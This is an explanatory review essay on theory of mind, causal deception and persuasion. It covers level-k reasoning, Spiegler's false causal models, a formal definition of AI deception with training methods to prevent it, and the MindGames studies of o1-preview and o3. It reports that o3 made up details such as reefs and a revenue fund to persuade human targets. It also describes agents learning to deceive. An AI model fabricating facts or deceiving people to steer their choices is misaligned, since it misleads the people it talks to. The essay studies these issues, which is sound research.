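In the guessing game, someone who misjudges the others' level by one step still makes a fairly close guess. In other games, the same mistake turns a win into a loss. Suppose that a level-0 player of rock-paper-scissors always plays rock out of habit. A level-1 player plays paper to beat rock, and a level-2 player plays scissors to beat paper. The level-2 player assumes that her opponent reasons exactly one level below her, so she loses every round to a level-0 player, whose rock beats her scissors.

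She does better if she accounts for her uncertainty about her opponent's level. Suppose a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and her opponent is at level 0 and plays rock with probability 0.4, or is at level 1 and plays paper with probability 0.6. Scissors then has an expected payoff of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Paper has an expected payoff of 0.4, since it beats rock and draws with paper. Neither choice protects her against an opponent who reasons at a higher level than she does. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi acknowledge the same weakness in interactive POMDPs, where an agent considers only opponents at lower levels and may fail to predict a more sophisticated one.

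Ann's demonstration with the lever failed because she overestimated how many levels deep Ben reasons. Pressing the button is safer because, if the lamp lights, Ben becomes more confident that the button turns it on, whatever he infers from her choice.

Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind*, propose that an agent should learn the average level as it plays. The agent starts with a gamma distribution over $\lambda$, with parameters $a$ and $b$ and an average of $a/b$. After $m$ rounds in which the opponent played at levels $k_1,\dots,k_m$, its new estimate is

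$$\lambda'=\frac{a+\sum_r k_r}{b+m}$$

An agent that starts with $a=3$ and $b=2$ expects an average level of 1.5. If its opponent then plays at levels 0, 1, 0 and 0, the estimate falls to 4/6, or 0.67, and the agent starts to plan for a simpler opponent.

This takes far less computation than an interactive POMDP because each level has a single policy, so the number of planning problems grows linearly with depth rather than exponentially. An agent that assumes everyone else is exactly one level lower has to solve these problems only once, while an agent that responds to a mixture of levels has to solve them again each time its estimate of the mixture changes. It also has to approximate its response to the mixture, since an exact solution may be impossible.

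Zhu and colleagues offer only theory and leave experiments to later work. The update assumes that the agent can tell which level its opponent played at. In rock-paper-scissors it often can't, because a level-3 player also plays rock, to beat a level-2 player's scissors. The framework also gives all players the same dynamics, so an agent using it can't represent a false belief about the lever. The agent could work out that Ben reasons simply, but it would have to attribute his pulling the lever to his level or his rewards.

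### When is it worth modelling a mind at all?

Deeper reasoning can make an agent worse off even when computing time is no constraint, as it did for the player who guessed 0. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (Gurney, 2026) cites a negotiation study in which de Weerd and colleagues found that reasoning about what others think you think helped in unpredictable settings but did harm in simpler ones. This fits the tiger problem, where modelling Ben didn't help in a one-turn game but helped more as the game got longer.

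Some tasks don't require theory of mind. Gurney points to simulations in which simple machines following a few fixed rules evolved behaviour that looks like cooperation and conflict. He also describes a programme run by DARPA, the American military research agency, that built AI coaches with something like theory of mind for search and rescue teams. The coaches helped, but the teams could do well without much social interaction, so the coaches had little need to model minds. The result is better evidence about the choice of tasks than about whether such modelling works.

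Gurney proposes a causal graph for deciding when to model the other side's mind in a conflict. Its four inputs are the complexity of the conflict, whether a mathematical solution exists, the agent's own sophistication, and how far the two sides' information differs. An agent that can calculate the best move from such a solution may not need to consider anyone's beliefs. Gurney also thinks there is nothing to gain from modelling the other's mind if both sides have the same information.

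The agent then divides its own sophistication by its estimate of the opponent's. If the result is far enough from 1 in either direction, the agent starts modelling the opponent. Gurney treats a ratio of 1 as a sign that the agent has judged its opponent accurately, but this seems wrong, because an agent that correctly recognises a weaker opponent would get a ratio above 1. The graph is theoretical, and Gurney offers it as a plan for simulations and experiments.

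In *Mind Your Theory*, Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) describe two steps. An agent first decides whether to model the other's mind and how deeply, and then works out what the other believes at that depth. A wrong answer alone doesn't show which step failed. They argue that most tests of language models examine only the second step, because the wording of the question gives away the depth. In a small check on two such tests, GPT-4o almost always identified the depth a question required. Most formal models also fix the depth in advance, although people may change theirs during an interaction, a possibility Grosskopf and Nagel studied in 2007.

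Wagner and colleagues' paper is mainly an argument rather than an experiment, but it draws on psychology to suggest when deeper reasoning helps. People who are cooperating often need very little of it, because they can rely on shared norms or goals. In competition, someone who reasons too shallowly may miss another's bad intentions. But reasoning too deeply can lead people to see harm where none was intended. If Ben suspects that Ann is reaching for the button only to mislead him, he will discount the best evidence he has about the lamp.

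## How can one agent give another a false causal model, and what limits it?

Ben would sometimes be right to suspect Ann. Until now he has seen everything she does to the lamp. If she can hide some of what she does, she can use sound evidence to lead him to a false conclusion.

### A hidden press

Ben gives the lever a probability of 0.8 of being the cause. Ann knows that it is the button, but wants him to go on pulling the lever. She pulls the lever in front of him while pressing the button behind her back, and the lamp lights. Ben thinks he has seen someone operate the lever alone:

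$$P(\text{lever}\mid\text{light})=\frac{0.8\times 0.9}{0.8\times 0.9+0.2\times 0.1}\approx 0.97$$

He has applied Bayes' rule correctly. His error is in the 0.1, which is the chance of light if the button is the cause and nobody has pressed it. If he suspects a secret press, that number goes up:

| Probability Ben gives to a secret press | Chance of light if the button is the cause | His belief in the lever after the light |
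|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.80 |

In the last row he learns nothing, just as when Ann openly operated both controls.

Repeating the trick works on a trusting Ben, whose belief in the lever reaches 0.997 after a second success. It works much less well if he thinks Ann is equally likely to be someone who always cheats or someone who never does. Either kind of Ann could produce an unbroken run of successes, so his belief can't rise above 0.89, however many he sees.

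Ann knows that the lamp lights nine times in ten when she presses the button, so she expects a trusting Ben to end up at 0.91 on average. If he thinks the probability of a secret press is 0.5, she still expects him to reach 0.83. He stays at 0.8 only if he is certain of the trick.

The trick works poorly against evidence that Ann doesn't control. If Ben pulls the lever by himself and the lamp stays dark, his belief falls from 0.97 back to 0.80. If the lamp stays dark on a second pull, his belief falls to 0.31.

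### True data and a reversed arrow

A false interpretation of true data can last longer, because more data of the same kind may not expose it. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) gives the example of a firm that advertises heavily every December and credits the campaign with sales that the holidays might have brought anyway.

Spiegler (2016), in *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations*, describes decision makers who have accurate long-run data but interpret it through their own causal graph $R$. Such an agent measures how each variable $x_i$ depends on its direct causes in the graph, $x_{R(i)}$, and multiplies the results:

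$$p_R(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_i p\bigl(x_i\mid x_{R(i)}\bigr)$$

Every factor on the right is a true frequency. The product can still be wrong if the graph leaves out a dependence that exists.

*Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution* (Spiegler, 2017) gives the example of the Dieter's Dilemma, in which a dieter chooses whether to take a supplement. The supplement has no effect on his health, which is good half the time either way. It affects a chemical in his blood, whose level is abnormal only when he is in poor health and has not taken the supplement. The true causal graph is supplement → chemical ← health. The dieter reverses the second arrow and believes supplement → chemical → health.

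Suppose that good health is worth 1 to him, the supplement costs 0.3, and he takes it on two days out of three. Six typical days look like this:

| Days | Supplement | Health | Chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | Good | Normal |
| 2 | Yes | Poor | Normal |
| 1 | No | Good | Normal |
| 1 | No | Poor | Abnormal |

The chemical's level is normal on five days, and he is healthy on three of them, so he concludes that a normal level gives him a 0.6 chance of good health. An abnormal level appears to rule out good health. With the supplement, his level is always normal, so he expects good health with probability 0.6. Without it, his level is normal half the time, so he expects 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The supplement therefore seems to be worth 0.3, exactly what it costs, and he has no reason to change his habit. In fact, he wastes an average of 0.2 a day.

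The apparent benefit depends on the habit. If he takes the supplement on a fraction $\alpha$ of days, it seems to raise his chance of good health by

$$\frac{0.5}{1+\alpha}$$

The benefit the dieter expects from the supplement is close to 0.5 if he hardly ever takes it and 0.25 if he always does. The more often he takes it, the more days there are when he is ill but his blood looks normal, so a normal level seems a weaker sign of good health. Spiegler calls a habit a personal equilibrium if it is the best choice given the beliefs it produces. If the supplement's cost is between 0.25 and 0.5, the dieter's equilibrium is to take it on some days and not others.

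His own records contain evidence against his graph. If the supplement affected health only through the chemical, taking it would make no difference on days when the chemical's level was normal. But among those days, he is healthy on two of the four when he took the supplement and on the only one when he didn't. He could also directly compare his health with and without the supplement. Spiegler suggests that he doesn't because his graph draws his attention to other correlations, or because the data are hard to get and he uses the chemical as a substitute.

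Nobody deceives the dieter in this story, but a supplement seller could give him the false graph without falsifying any blood tests. In an earlier draft of his paper, Spiegler (2014) applies the same structure to a government whose debt is high when it spends freely and growth is low. Spending has no effect on growth in this example, but a government that thinks debt causes low growth may cut useful programmes to protect growth.

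Spiegler points out that adding arrows to the true graph never distorts the beliefs of an agent with this much data. If the dieter had drawn an extra arrow from supplement to health, he would have measured its effect and found none. To mislead him, a seller has to make him reverse an arrow or leave one out.

With little data, an extra arrow in a causal model is enough to mislead people, because a few chance successes can make a useless action look effective. People may also credit a change entirely to the most recent conspicuous action. In another of Spiegler's models, a series of policymakers exploits this habit by choosing when to act. The economy follows a steady trend with temporary shocks, and no reform affects the trend. If the trend adds 1 per period and a bad shock has just taken away 4, the economy should improve by 5 in the next period without any reform. After a good shock of 4,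 it should fall by 3. The policymakers therefore introduce reforms after bad shocks, and the public credits them with the recovery.

### Errors that cancel out

The dieter is wrong about what the supplement does, but his expectations about his health are correct on average. He expects good health with probability 0.6 on two days out of three and 0.3 on the third. That averages 0.5, which is how often he is healthy.

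In *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions be Systematically Fooled?*, Spiegler considers an agent who sees one variable and estimates the others from it, using his own causal graph fitted to the true distribution. Spiegler proves that the agent's estimates are correct on average for every possible distribution if and only if his graph is perfect, which means that any two direct causes of the same variable have an arrow between them. The dieter's chain is perfect because no variable in it has two direct causes.

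The "if" part of the proof is short. In a perfect graph, the agent's overall probability for each single variable is correct. This holds for the variable he sees, $x_0$, and for the one he estimates, $x_i$:

$$\sum_{x_0}p(x_0)\,p_R(x_i\mid x_0)=\sum_{x_0}p_R(x_0)\,p_R(x_i\mid x_0)=p_R(x_i)=p(x_i)$$

If the graph is not perfect, the agent may overlook a correlation between two causes. Suppose a lamp lights only when two switches are both on. Both are on 40% of the time, both are off 40%, and each is on alone 10%. Someone who thinks the switches are independent expects a 50% chance of light when he sees the first one on, since the second is on half the time, and no light when the first is off. His estimates average 25%, but the lamp is lit 40% of the time.

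This kind of error matters when someone gains from the average mistake. In Spiegler's main example, a central bank can raise output only by making inflation higher than people expect. If people's causal graph is perfect, the surprises cancel out and the bank gains nothing on average. But if they think that output and the bank's policy cause inflation independently, the bank can make them underestimate inflation on average. It can't do this if all the variables are jointly normal, because the estimates are then unbiased whatever the graph. The theorem doesn't prevent the supplement seller from profiting, because that profit depends on the difference between 0.6 and 0.3.

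### Competing stories

People often hear several causal accounts of the same facts. Economists have proposed two theories of which account people adopt. Ambuehl and Thysen (2024) describe both theories and test their assumptions in *Choosing between Causal Interpretations*.

In the theory of competing narratives, which Kfir Eliaz and Spiegler published in 2020, people adopt the account that lets them expect the best outcome. A false account can therefore persist indefinitely. Ambuehl and Thysen use the example of two accounts of masks in an epidemic, a true one in which masks reduce infection and a false one in which they do nothing. If nearly everyone wears a mask, infections are low, and under the false account people can expect them to stay low without the nuisance of masks. If few people wear one, infections are high, and only the true account offers a way to reduce them.

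For example, suppose that the risk of infection is 0.4 if nobody wears a mask and falls steadily to 0.1 if everybody does, and that the nuisance of wearing one is as bad as a 0.05 risk of infection. People who believe the true account always expect a total loss of 0.15. Those who believe the false one expect a loss equal to the current risk, which is 0.13 when 90% wear masks and 0.25 when 50% do. The two accounts are equally attractive when 83% wear masks. People switch to the false account above that share and back to the true one below it, so neither can fully replace the other.

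Joshua Schwartzstein and Adi Sunderam's 2021 theory of model persuasion assumes instead that people adopt the account that best fits the data they already have, so a persuader can tailor an account to those data. Suppose that Ben pulls the lever on six evenings and the loose contact happens to light the lamp on the second and fifth. If the lever does nothing, the probability of this record is 0.1² × 0.9⁴, or about 0.007. Ann notices that it rained on those two evenings and tells Ben that the lever works only in the rain. On her account, the probability of the record is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. Her account fits 81 times as well as the true one, because on the true account both successes were chance. But she fitted it only to past evenings, and if the lever fails on the next two rainy evenings, the two accounts will fit all eight evenings equally well.

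### Do people adopt the accounts they are given?

Ambuehl and Thysen gave people a choice between two or three causal interpretations of the same data. Each came with a graph of four variables, a recommended level of a costly action, and a predicted payoff. Participants could also look at charts of the correlations, which in principle were enough to rule out the wrong interpretations. The computer then carried out the recommendation they chose and paid them according to the true model.

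The action's cost rose with the square of its size, so following an optimistic interpretation could greatly reduce an agent's gain. For example, suppose each unit of the action adds 2 to the outcome, and $A$ units cost $A^2/2$. An agent who believes the correct interpretation would choose 2 units and expect a gain of 2. An agent who believes each unit adds 4 would choose 4 units and expect a gain of 8, but would get 2 × 4 − 8 = 0.

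The researchers ran the experiment with university students, and a shorter and simpler version with members of the American public. They estimated how many people used each way of choosing:

| | Students | American public |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently found the correct interpretation | Nearly 40% | 5% |
| Used simple correlations, but not conditional ones | 15% | 20% |
| Made no effective use of the data | 45% | 75% |
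| Favoured the highest promise | 15% | Over 40% |
| Favoured the lowest recommended action | 30% | 40% |

The first three rows group people by how they used the data and the last two by how they used the advice, so the groups overlap. A conditional correlation is measured while holding another variable fixed, as when the dieter looks only at days with a normal chemical level.

Neither theory describes most people. Members of the public often chose the most hopeful account, but students rarely did, and most of the public did not show the skill needed to check the fit. When a change to the experiment led members of the public to view the charts 13 percentage points more often, the share who consistently found the correct interpretation did not rise. Many people in both groups instead took the cheapest advice, which makes them hard to sell a supplement to but easy to persuade that masks are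 useless. They may have been reluctant to pay for an action whose effects they didn't understand.

Simplicity didn't help an account much either. Among the students, 23% preferred more complex graphs and 10% preferred simpler ones. Ambuehl and Thysen suggest that people may distrust a simple graph because it rules out more connections.

The variables were abstract, so participants had no earlier beliefs to defend and no reason to trust one source over another. Earlier beliefs and trust would both matter outside the laboratory. An earlier experiment by Chad Kendall and Constantin Charles (2022) gave people raw data and causal models to interpret it with, but no recommendations or promises. Ambuehl and Thysen report that the models still significantly changed what people chose, and that people who received conflicting models tended to choose an action in between.

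### What counts as deception?

A firm that believes its own story about December advertising may spread the same false model as one that knows better. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition that separates the two. It comes from earlier work by Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues on structural causal games, which are games described by causal graphs. Agent $S$ deceives agent $T$ about a proposition if:

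1. $S$ intentionally causes $T$'s decision,
2. $T$ believes the proposition and it is false, and
3. $S$ does not believe it.

The definition describes belief and intention in terms of behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition was false. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would be willing to act differently if that outcome were guaranteed anyway.

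In one example, a defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and a rival can't tell which. Retreating is worth 1 to a weak defender, but avoiding an attack is worth 2. The rival attacks only defenders that retreat, so a weak defender stands its ground, as a strong one would, and deceives the rival about its strength.

The propositions in this definition are about the values of variables, so "the lever lights the lamp" qualifies only if the wiring is itself a variable, with the values "lever" and "button". Suppose it is, and that Ben now gives the lever a probability of only 0.4 and is about to try the button. Ann's hidden press raises that probability to 0.86, so he pulls the lever instead. All three conditions then hold. Ann wanted him to pull the lever, and would not have used the trick if he had been going to pull it anyway. He acts as though he knew that the lever was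 the cause, and she doesn't believe that it is.

If Ben's belief in the lever instead starts at 0.8, he would have pulled it without the trick, so Ann has not caused his decision and the definition doesn't count her trick as deception. Yet she has made him harder to correct. Without the trick, one successful press of the button alone would have lowered his belief in the lever to 0.31. After the trick, the same press lowers it only to 0.80. A modeller would count the trick as deception if the game included Ben's later decisions, but not if it ended with his next choice.

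A demonstration can also mislead without hiding or faking anything. Suppose Ann films herself pulling the lever until the loose contact happens to light the lamp, and shows Ben only that clip. By the definition in *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations*, she hasn't lied, because lying requires saying something one believes to be false in order to make someone believe it. But if Ben takes the clip for an ordinary attempt, his belief again rises from 0.4 to 0.86, and he pulls the lever. This still meets the definition of deception, because none of its three conditions requires the evidence to be false. If he knew she had kept filming until the lamp lit, his belief would stay at 0.4, since she could have got such a clip whichever control was the cause.

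Ann pulled the lever to show Ben that it does nothing, but he concluded that it works. She didn't deceive him, because she intended him to press the button, not to form that false belief. Someone who sincerely passes on a false causal model isn't a deceiver either, because the third condition requires that the deceiver not believe it. A seller who would tell the same story whether or not it was true does meet that condition, since by the behavioural test he doesn't believe the story.

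Sahbane and colleagues tried two ways of preventing deception in agents that learn by trial and error. One removes the link between the agent's action and the other player's decision during training, so the agent gains nothing by influencing that decision. The other, called shielding, adopts an improved policy only if it passes a check for deception. Both produced honest behaviour in the game with the weak defender. In a second game, the agent could earn a reward only by influencing the other player's decision, honestly or not, and the agent trained without the link learned nothing. Removing the link would likewise stop Ann from teaching Ben as well as from tricking him. Shielding produced the best honest policy in both games, but it needs a safe policy to start from and has to check every possible situation, which was easy only because the games were tiny.

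### Deceivers and sceptics

Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, simulated a buyer and a seller who reason to different nesting depths. The seller watches the buyer walk to an apple or an orange and eat it, then sets a price for each fruit. The buyer then has to buy one. Her values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the distances and the prices. The seller doesn't know her values and at first treats every split as equally likely.

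In a simplified version, where nobody makes mistakes and prices are whole numbers, the buyer gains by deceiving the seller. The apple is 7 steps away and worth 7.5 to her, while the orange is 3 steps away and worth 2.5. If she ignores the seller, she walks to the apple and gains 0.5. The seller infers that the apple is worth at least 7 to her and charges 7 for it, so she gains another 0.5 when she buys it, for a total of 1. If she plans ahead, she eats the orange instead, at a loss of 0.5. The seller now thinks that the apple is worth at most 7 to her and perhaps much less, and his best choice is to charge 4 for the apple and 6 for the orange. She buys the apple, gains 3.5, and ends up with 3.

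A more sophisticated seller allows for this. He works out that a buyer who plans ahead will walk to the apple only if it is worth more than 8.5 to her. If she does, he charges 8. Whether his scepticism pays depends on who the buyer is. The figures below are his average income when the buyer has walked to the apple:

| | Buyer who ignores the seller | Buyer who plans ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting seller | 7 | 7 |
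| Sceptical seller | 6 | 8 |

The sceptic loses money on the straightforward buyer because a third of such buyers value the apple between 7 and 8, so they refuse to pay 8 for it and buy the orange for 2 instead.

In Alon and colleagues' full simulations, buyers and sellers behaved similarly. When one fruit was very close, a buyer who planned ahead took it regardless of which she preferred, so the sceptical seller learned nothing from her choice and ignored it. A still more sophisticated buyer tried to deceive the sceptic, but had little opportunity and mostly behaved like the buyer one level below her. Deeper reasoning may therefore bring diminishing gains, at least in a game this simple. The agents only maximised their own rewards, using a model of another player whose interests conflicted with theirs, and nobody had programmed them to deceive or to be suspicious.

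Rewarding agents for predicting each other's beliefs can make them better at deceiving. Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a team to stay close to a target without revealing to an adversary which of two landmarks was the target. Team members with this extra reward scored 2.76 on average, against 2.21 without it, and sometimes swapped landmarks during a game. The adversary also did better when it had the extra reward instead. These are preliminary results from five training runs in one simple environment.

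The false beliefs in both studies were about facts: what a buyer likes and which landmark is the target. But the harm from misplaced suspicion doesn't depend on whether a belief is about a fact or a cause. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* reports simulations in which overcautious agents wrongly concluded that an honest partner was trying to trick them, and did worse as a result. The paper suggests that paranoia may come from applying too much strategic reasoning to sincere behaviour, rather than from a poor theory of mind.

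In the lamp example, distrust can likewise keep an agent from learning a true cause. Suppose that Ann honestly presses the button alone and the lamp lights. If Ben trusts her, he raises his probability for the button from 0.2 to 0.69 and switches to it. If he thinks there is a 0.5 chance that she secretly pulled the lever too, he raises it only to 0.31 and keeps pulling the lever, so he gets light one time in ten instead of nine times in ten. He can avoid both wrongly trusting Ann and wrongly doubting her by asking her to leave the room and pressing the button himself. If the lamp lights then, he can move to 0.69 without deciding whether she is honest.

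## Do language models plan changes to what others believe?

Before each demonstration and each trick in the lamp room, Ann had to work out what Ben would conclude from it. Ho and colleagues argue that people use theory of mind for this kind of planning as well as for prediction, although psychologists have mostly studied prediction. Large language models already act as tutors, therapists and companions, which raises the question of whether they too can plan changes to what others believe. A model that can predict what someone believes may still be unable to plan how to change it.

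### Why planning is harder than prediction

Ho and colleagues add a harder problem to their food-truck story. Grace wants Harold to find the truck in the south lot without their officemate Luke learning where it is. She can tell them both that there are free T-shirts in the south lot. Both will believe her, but only Harold wants a T-shirt, so only he will go there and see the truck. To find this plan, Grace has to combine a belief she can cause with a desire that only Harold has. She couldn't find it by remembering what usually makes people believe a truck is in a certain place, because T-shirts have nothing to do with trucks.

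Grace only has to follow events forward from the present to predict what Harold will do, but to plan, she has to search a huge number of possible actions for one that leads to an otherwise unlikely outcome, comparing candidates as she goes.

People seem to plan changes to what others believe, and not only when they teach. Someone who dislikes a friend's favourite food may call it "not bad" to be honest without hurting the friend's feelings. Preschoolers who want to impress someone adjust their behaviour to what that person already knows. Adults can get worse at managing impressions when they have something else to think about, which suggests that it takes deliberate effort. In their study of changing minds, Wu, Schulz and Saxe report that both adults and children use the causal structure of theory of mind to influence what others do.

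But people also influence each other by habit. If Harold smiles whenever Grace uses a certain phrase, she may start using it more often without thinking about what is on his mind. Ho and colleagues add that most experiments offer only a few possible actions and goals, so they don't test the search through many options that makes planning hard.

A question-and-answer test such as the Sally-Anne test can't show whether a language model plans. Like Grace forecasting Harold's walk, a model can get the right answer from a regularity, one it could have learned from its training text. Open-ended persuasion is also an ambiguous test. Models have talked people out of conspiracy theories, but they might have done so with stock arguments that work on many people, whatever the listener believes.

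### The rules of MindGames

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduced MindGames, a game in which stock arguments don't work. A persuader and a target discuss three proposals, for example for developing language models. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect each of three things, such as safety, development speed and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five. The persuader has eight messages to get the target to choose a particular proposal.

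The target is a simple program. It likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each of the three things, and it scores a proposal by adding 1 for each effect it likes and subtracting 1 for each effect it dislikes. An effect it doesn't know about counts as zero. It believes whatever the persuader tells it about the proposals, and the rules don't allow false information. It answers questions about what it knows and likes but never volunteers anything. If two proposals tie, it stays with the one it preferred earlier. The language model GPT-4o classifies the persuader's messages as questions or disclosures, and the program gives a scripted reply.

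Moore and colleagues generated the games so that the target starts out preferring a proposal the persuader doesn't want, and would choose a different unwanted proposal if it knew everything. The target chooses the persuader's proposal only if it learns two particular facts and not the others. The persuader therefore can't win by telling the target everything or by talking only about its own proposal.

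The game has two conditions. In the revealed condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and likes, and could win with a single message. In the hidden condition, the persuader has to find this out by asking.

### One game, step by step

The same researchers ran a follow-up with the same rules, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. In one of its hidden games, OpenAI's model o3 had to get the target to choose proposal A. The target disliked safety and control, development speed and public trust alike. The researchers don't list the four effects it didn't know about, but its replies fit the ones marked below:

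| Proposal | Safety and control | Development speed | Public trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lowers (unknown) | Raises (unknown) | Raises |
| B | Raises | Lowers (unknown) | No effect |
| C | Raises | Raises (unknown) | Lowers |

The target's scores depend on which of the four it has learned:

| What the target has learned | A | B | C | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | −1 | −1 | 0 | C |
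| A lowers safety | 0 | −1 | 0 | C, because it preferred C first |
| A lowers safety and C raises speed | 0 | −1 | −1 | A |
| All four effects | −1 | 0 | −1 | B |
| A raises speed and B lowers speed | −2 | 0 | 0 | C, because it preferred C first |

A good persuader would first ask the target what it likes and what it knows. From the answers, the persuader would learn that it is worth mentioning A's effect on safety but not its effect on speed.

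o3 instead opened by praising A for speeding up progress and raising public trust, and criticised B for slowing progress down. This message produced the last row of the table. The target now knew two of the facts that o3 should have kept from it, and o3 had no way to take them back. Even if it went on to say that A lowers safety, A would reach only −1, while B would stay at 0. The game was lost after one message. o3 first asked about the target's likes in its fourth message, and its question assumed that the target would want more speed and more trust.

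A persuader who reveals facts at random will sometimes win. Of the nine facts, two are needed, two spoil the result and the target already knows the other five. If the persuader draws $n$ facts, possibly repeating some, the chance of revealing both needed facts and neither of the harmful ones is

$$\frac{7^n-2\cdot 6^n+5^n}{9^n}$$

Of the $9^n$ equally likely sequences of draws, $7^n$ avoid the harmful facts. We subtract the sequences that miss a needed fact, $6^n$ for each of the two, and add back the $5^n$ that miss both because they were subtracted twice. With random disclosure, the chance of drawing both needed facts and no harmful ones is highest at six draws, where it is 7.5%. Moore and colleagues rounded this up to 10% for their first tests.

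### People against o1-preview

In the 2025 study, 124 people played about 200 games in each condition, and each language model also played 200. People won 29% of the hidden games, well above the baseline. They won 22% of the revealed games, which wasn't significantly different from their hidden result (p = 0.071). Some people never won, while others won every game they played.

The September 2024 version of OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of the revealed games, but it did not do significantly better than the 10% baseline when the target's mind was hidden (p = 0.133). (The paper's text is inconsistent about the win rate in hidden games, as the differences it reports imply 10% in one place and 18% in another.) DeepSeek-R1, another model that reasons at length before answering, won about 70% of the revealed games. GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1, which don't reason at length first, won 20%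 or fewer. These other models all did about as badly as o1-preview in the hidden games.

In the transcripts, people asked about everything the target knew and liked in about 40% of games, while no model did so in more than 23%. In its first message, o1-preview revealed an average of 2.3 facts, compared with 0.5 for people. People's success rate in the hidden games rose from zero after one message to 20% after three and 29% after eight. The models did no better after eight messages than after one.

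### Would better instructions have helped?

If the models failed only because they didn't ask, telling them to ask might fix the problem. Moore and colleagues tried four variations on the hidden condition, with just 20 games for each. One described the target as an automated system and avoided words such as "think" and "believe". Another added a hint that the persuader might want to ask about the target's preferences. A third first showed the model an example of a perfectly played game. The last replaced free conversation with a menu that let the model ask about the target's likes, ask about its knowledge or reveal a fact.

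All four variations led o1-preview to ask more complete sets of questions, but the hint did not improve its results. It won 60% of games after seeing the example and 80% with the menu, about the same as when it could see the target's mind from the start. DeepSeek-R1 improved only with the menu. GPT-4o and the Llama models also asked more, in some cases every time, but won no more often.

Winning a hidden game therefore requires finding out what the target thinks and working out which facts will change its choice. GPT-4o and the Llama models couldn't work out which facts to use, even when they had the answers about what the target thought. o1-preview could, and it could also find out what the target thought if someone listed the options, but it seldom asked unprompted. This failure is narrower than having no model of other minds. It still matters for tutoring, where nobody lists the options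 and a tutor who never checks what a pupil believes will often teach the wrong thing.

### o3 against a program and against people

The 2026 follow-up tested the April 2025 version of o3 in three experiments, each with a different kind of target. The first kept the program as the target and compared o3 with the people from the earlier study. The second replaced the program with people who were told what to prefer and earned a bonus for choosing accordingly. In the third, the targets kept their own preferences, which the researchers estimated from a survey.

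| Target | Persuader | Wins, mind hidden | Wins, mind revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | People | 29% | 22% |
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Person with assigned values | People | 34% | 35% |
| Person with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| Person with their own values | People | 37% | 54% |
| Person with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |

Against the program, o3 showed the same pattern as o1-preview. In the hidden condition it won 6% of the time, which was no better than chance and far less often than people did (p < 0.001). When the targets were human, o3 won more often than people did in every condition.

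However, o3's lead over people was statistically significant only when the persuader could see the target's mind (p = 0.005 with assigned values and p = 0.013 with real ones). The second result just misses significance after correcting for testing several hypotheses. When the target's mind was hidden, the differences of 17 and 6 percentage points could have been due to chance.

The samples were also small. The researchers had planned to drop any game in which the target's first choice didn't match their supposed values, which removed 182 of 413 games from the second experiment and 224 of 422 from the third. The 94% figure comes from only 18 games. When the researchers put the excluded games back, o3's lead in the third experiment became significant in both conditions, but its apparent benefit from seeing the target's mind was no longer significant.

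### Why human targets were easier to persuade

o3 did not start behaving like a better planner when it met people. In the hidden condition, it asked 4.7 questions per game of the program but only 0.4 of people with assigned values and 0.6 of people with their own. It still revealed more than four facts per game in each experiment.

To find out what had persuaded the human targets, Moore and colleagues used the game transcripts to calculate what the program would have chosen after the same disclosures. In the hidden games with assigned values, o3 would have won 2% instead of 51%, and human persuaders would have won 2% instead of 34%. These targets therefore rarely changed their choices because they were told the right pair of facts.

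One difference is how people handle ties. In the worked game, telling the program that A lowers safety makes A and C equally good, and the program still chooses C. A person could just as well choose A, the option the persuader wants, so one well-chosen fact could be enough. In the second experiment, 20% of human targets' choices differed from the program's but were equally good on the information they had. Another 19% turned out better for the target than the program's choice would have, and none turned out worse, so the targets weren't simply making mistakes.

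People also volunteer information. A human target might ask which option is best for the environment, which reveals what they care about and what they don't know. That leaves o3 with less to find out and makes a hidden game more like a revealed one. But this can't be the whole explanation, because if o3 had used the information to pick the right facts, the program would have accepted those facts too.

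The content of o3's messages seems to have mattered more than their length or the number of facts in them. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 also gained by flooding people with information, but their own check gives this little support. In the second experiment, longer messages were associated with less success, and the number of facts revealed made no detectable difference. After the researchers controlled for both, o3's lead over people in the hidden games became larger and statistically significant.

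The published conversations suggest that o3 may have persuaded people partly by making up details. One person asked how a proposal for ocean energy would help marine life. o3 replied that the devices would float on light moorings, that their textured frames would act as artificial reefs, and that 2% of project revenue would pay for restoring kelp and coral. The person chose that proposal. The game specified only whether each proposal raised or lowered each thing, so o3 had made up the reefs and the revenue. A few sample conversations can't show how often this happened or whether it decided the result, but made-up details wouldn't affect a program that considers only the direction of an effect.

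### Does persuasion show theory of mind?

Moore and colleagues conclude that a persuader can succeed without planning around the target's mind. The replayed transcripts support this well, since nearly all the successful persuasion of human targets in the hidden condition would have failed on a listener who responded only to relevant facts. Like o3, human persuaders asked far fewer questions of human targets than of the program, and they persuaded people mostly in ways that would not have worked on the program. A high score on a persuasion test is therefore good evidence that a model can influence people, but poor evidence that it understands minds.

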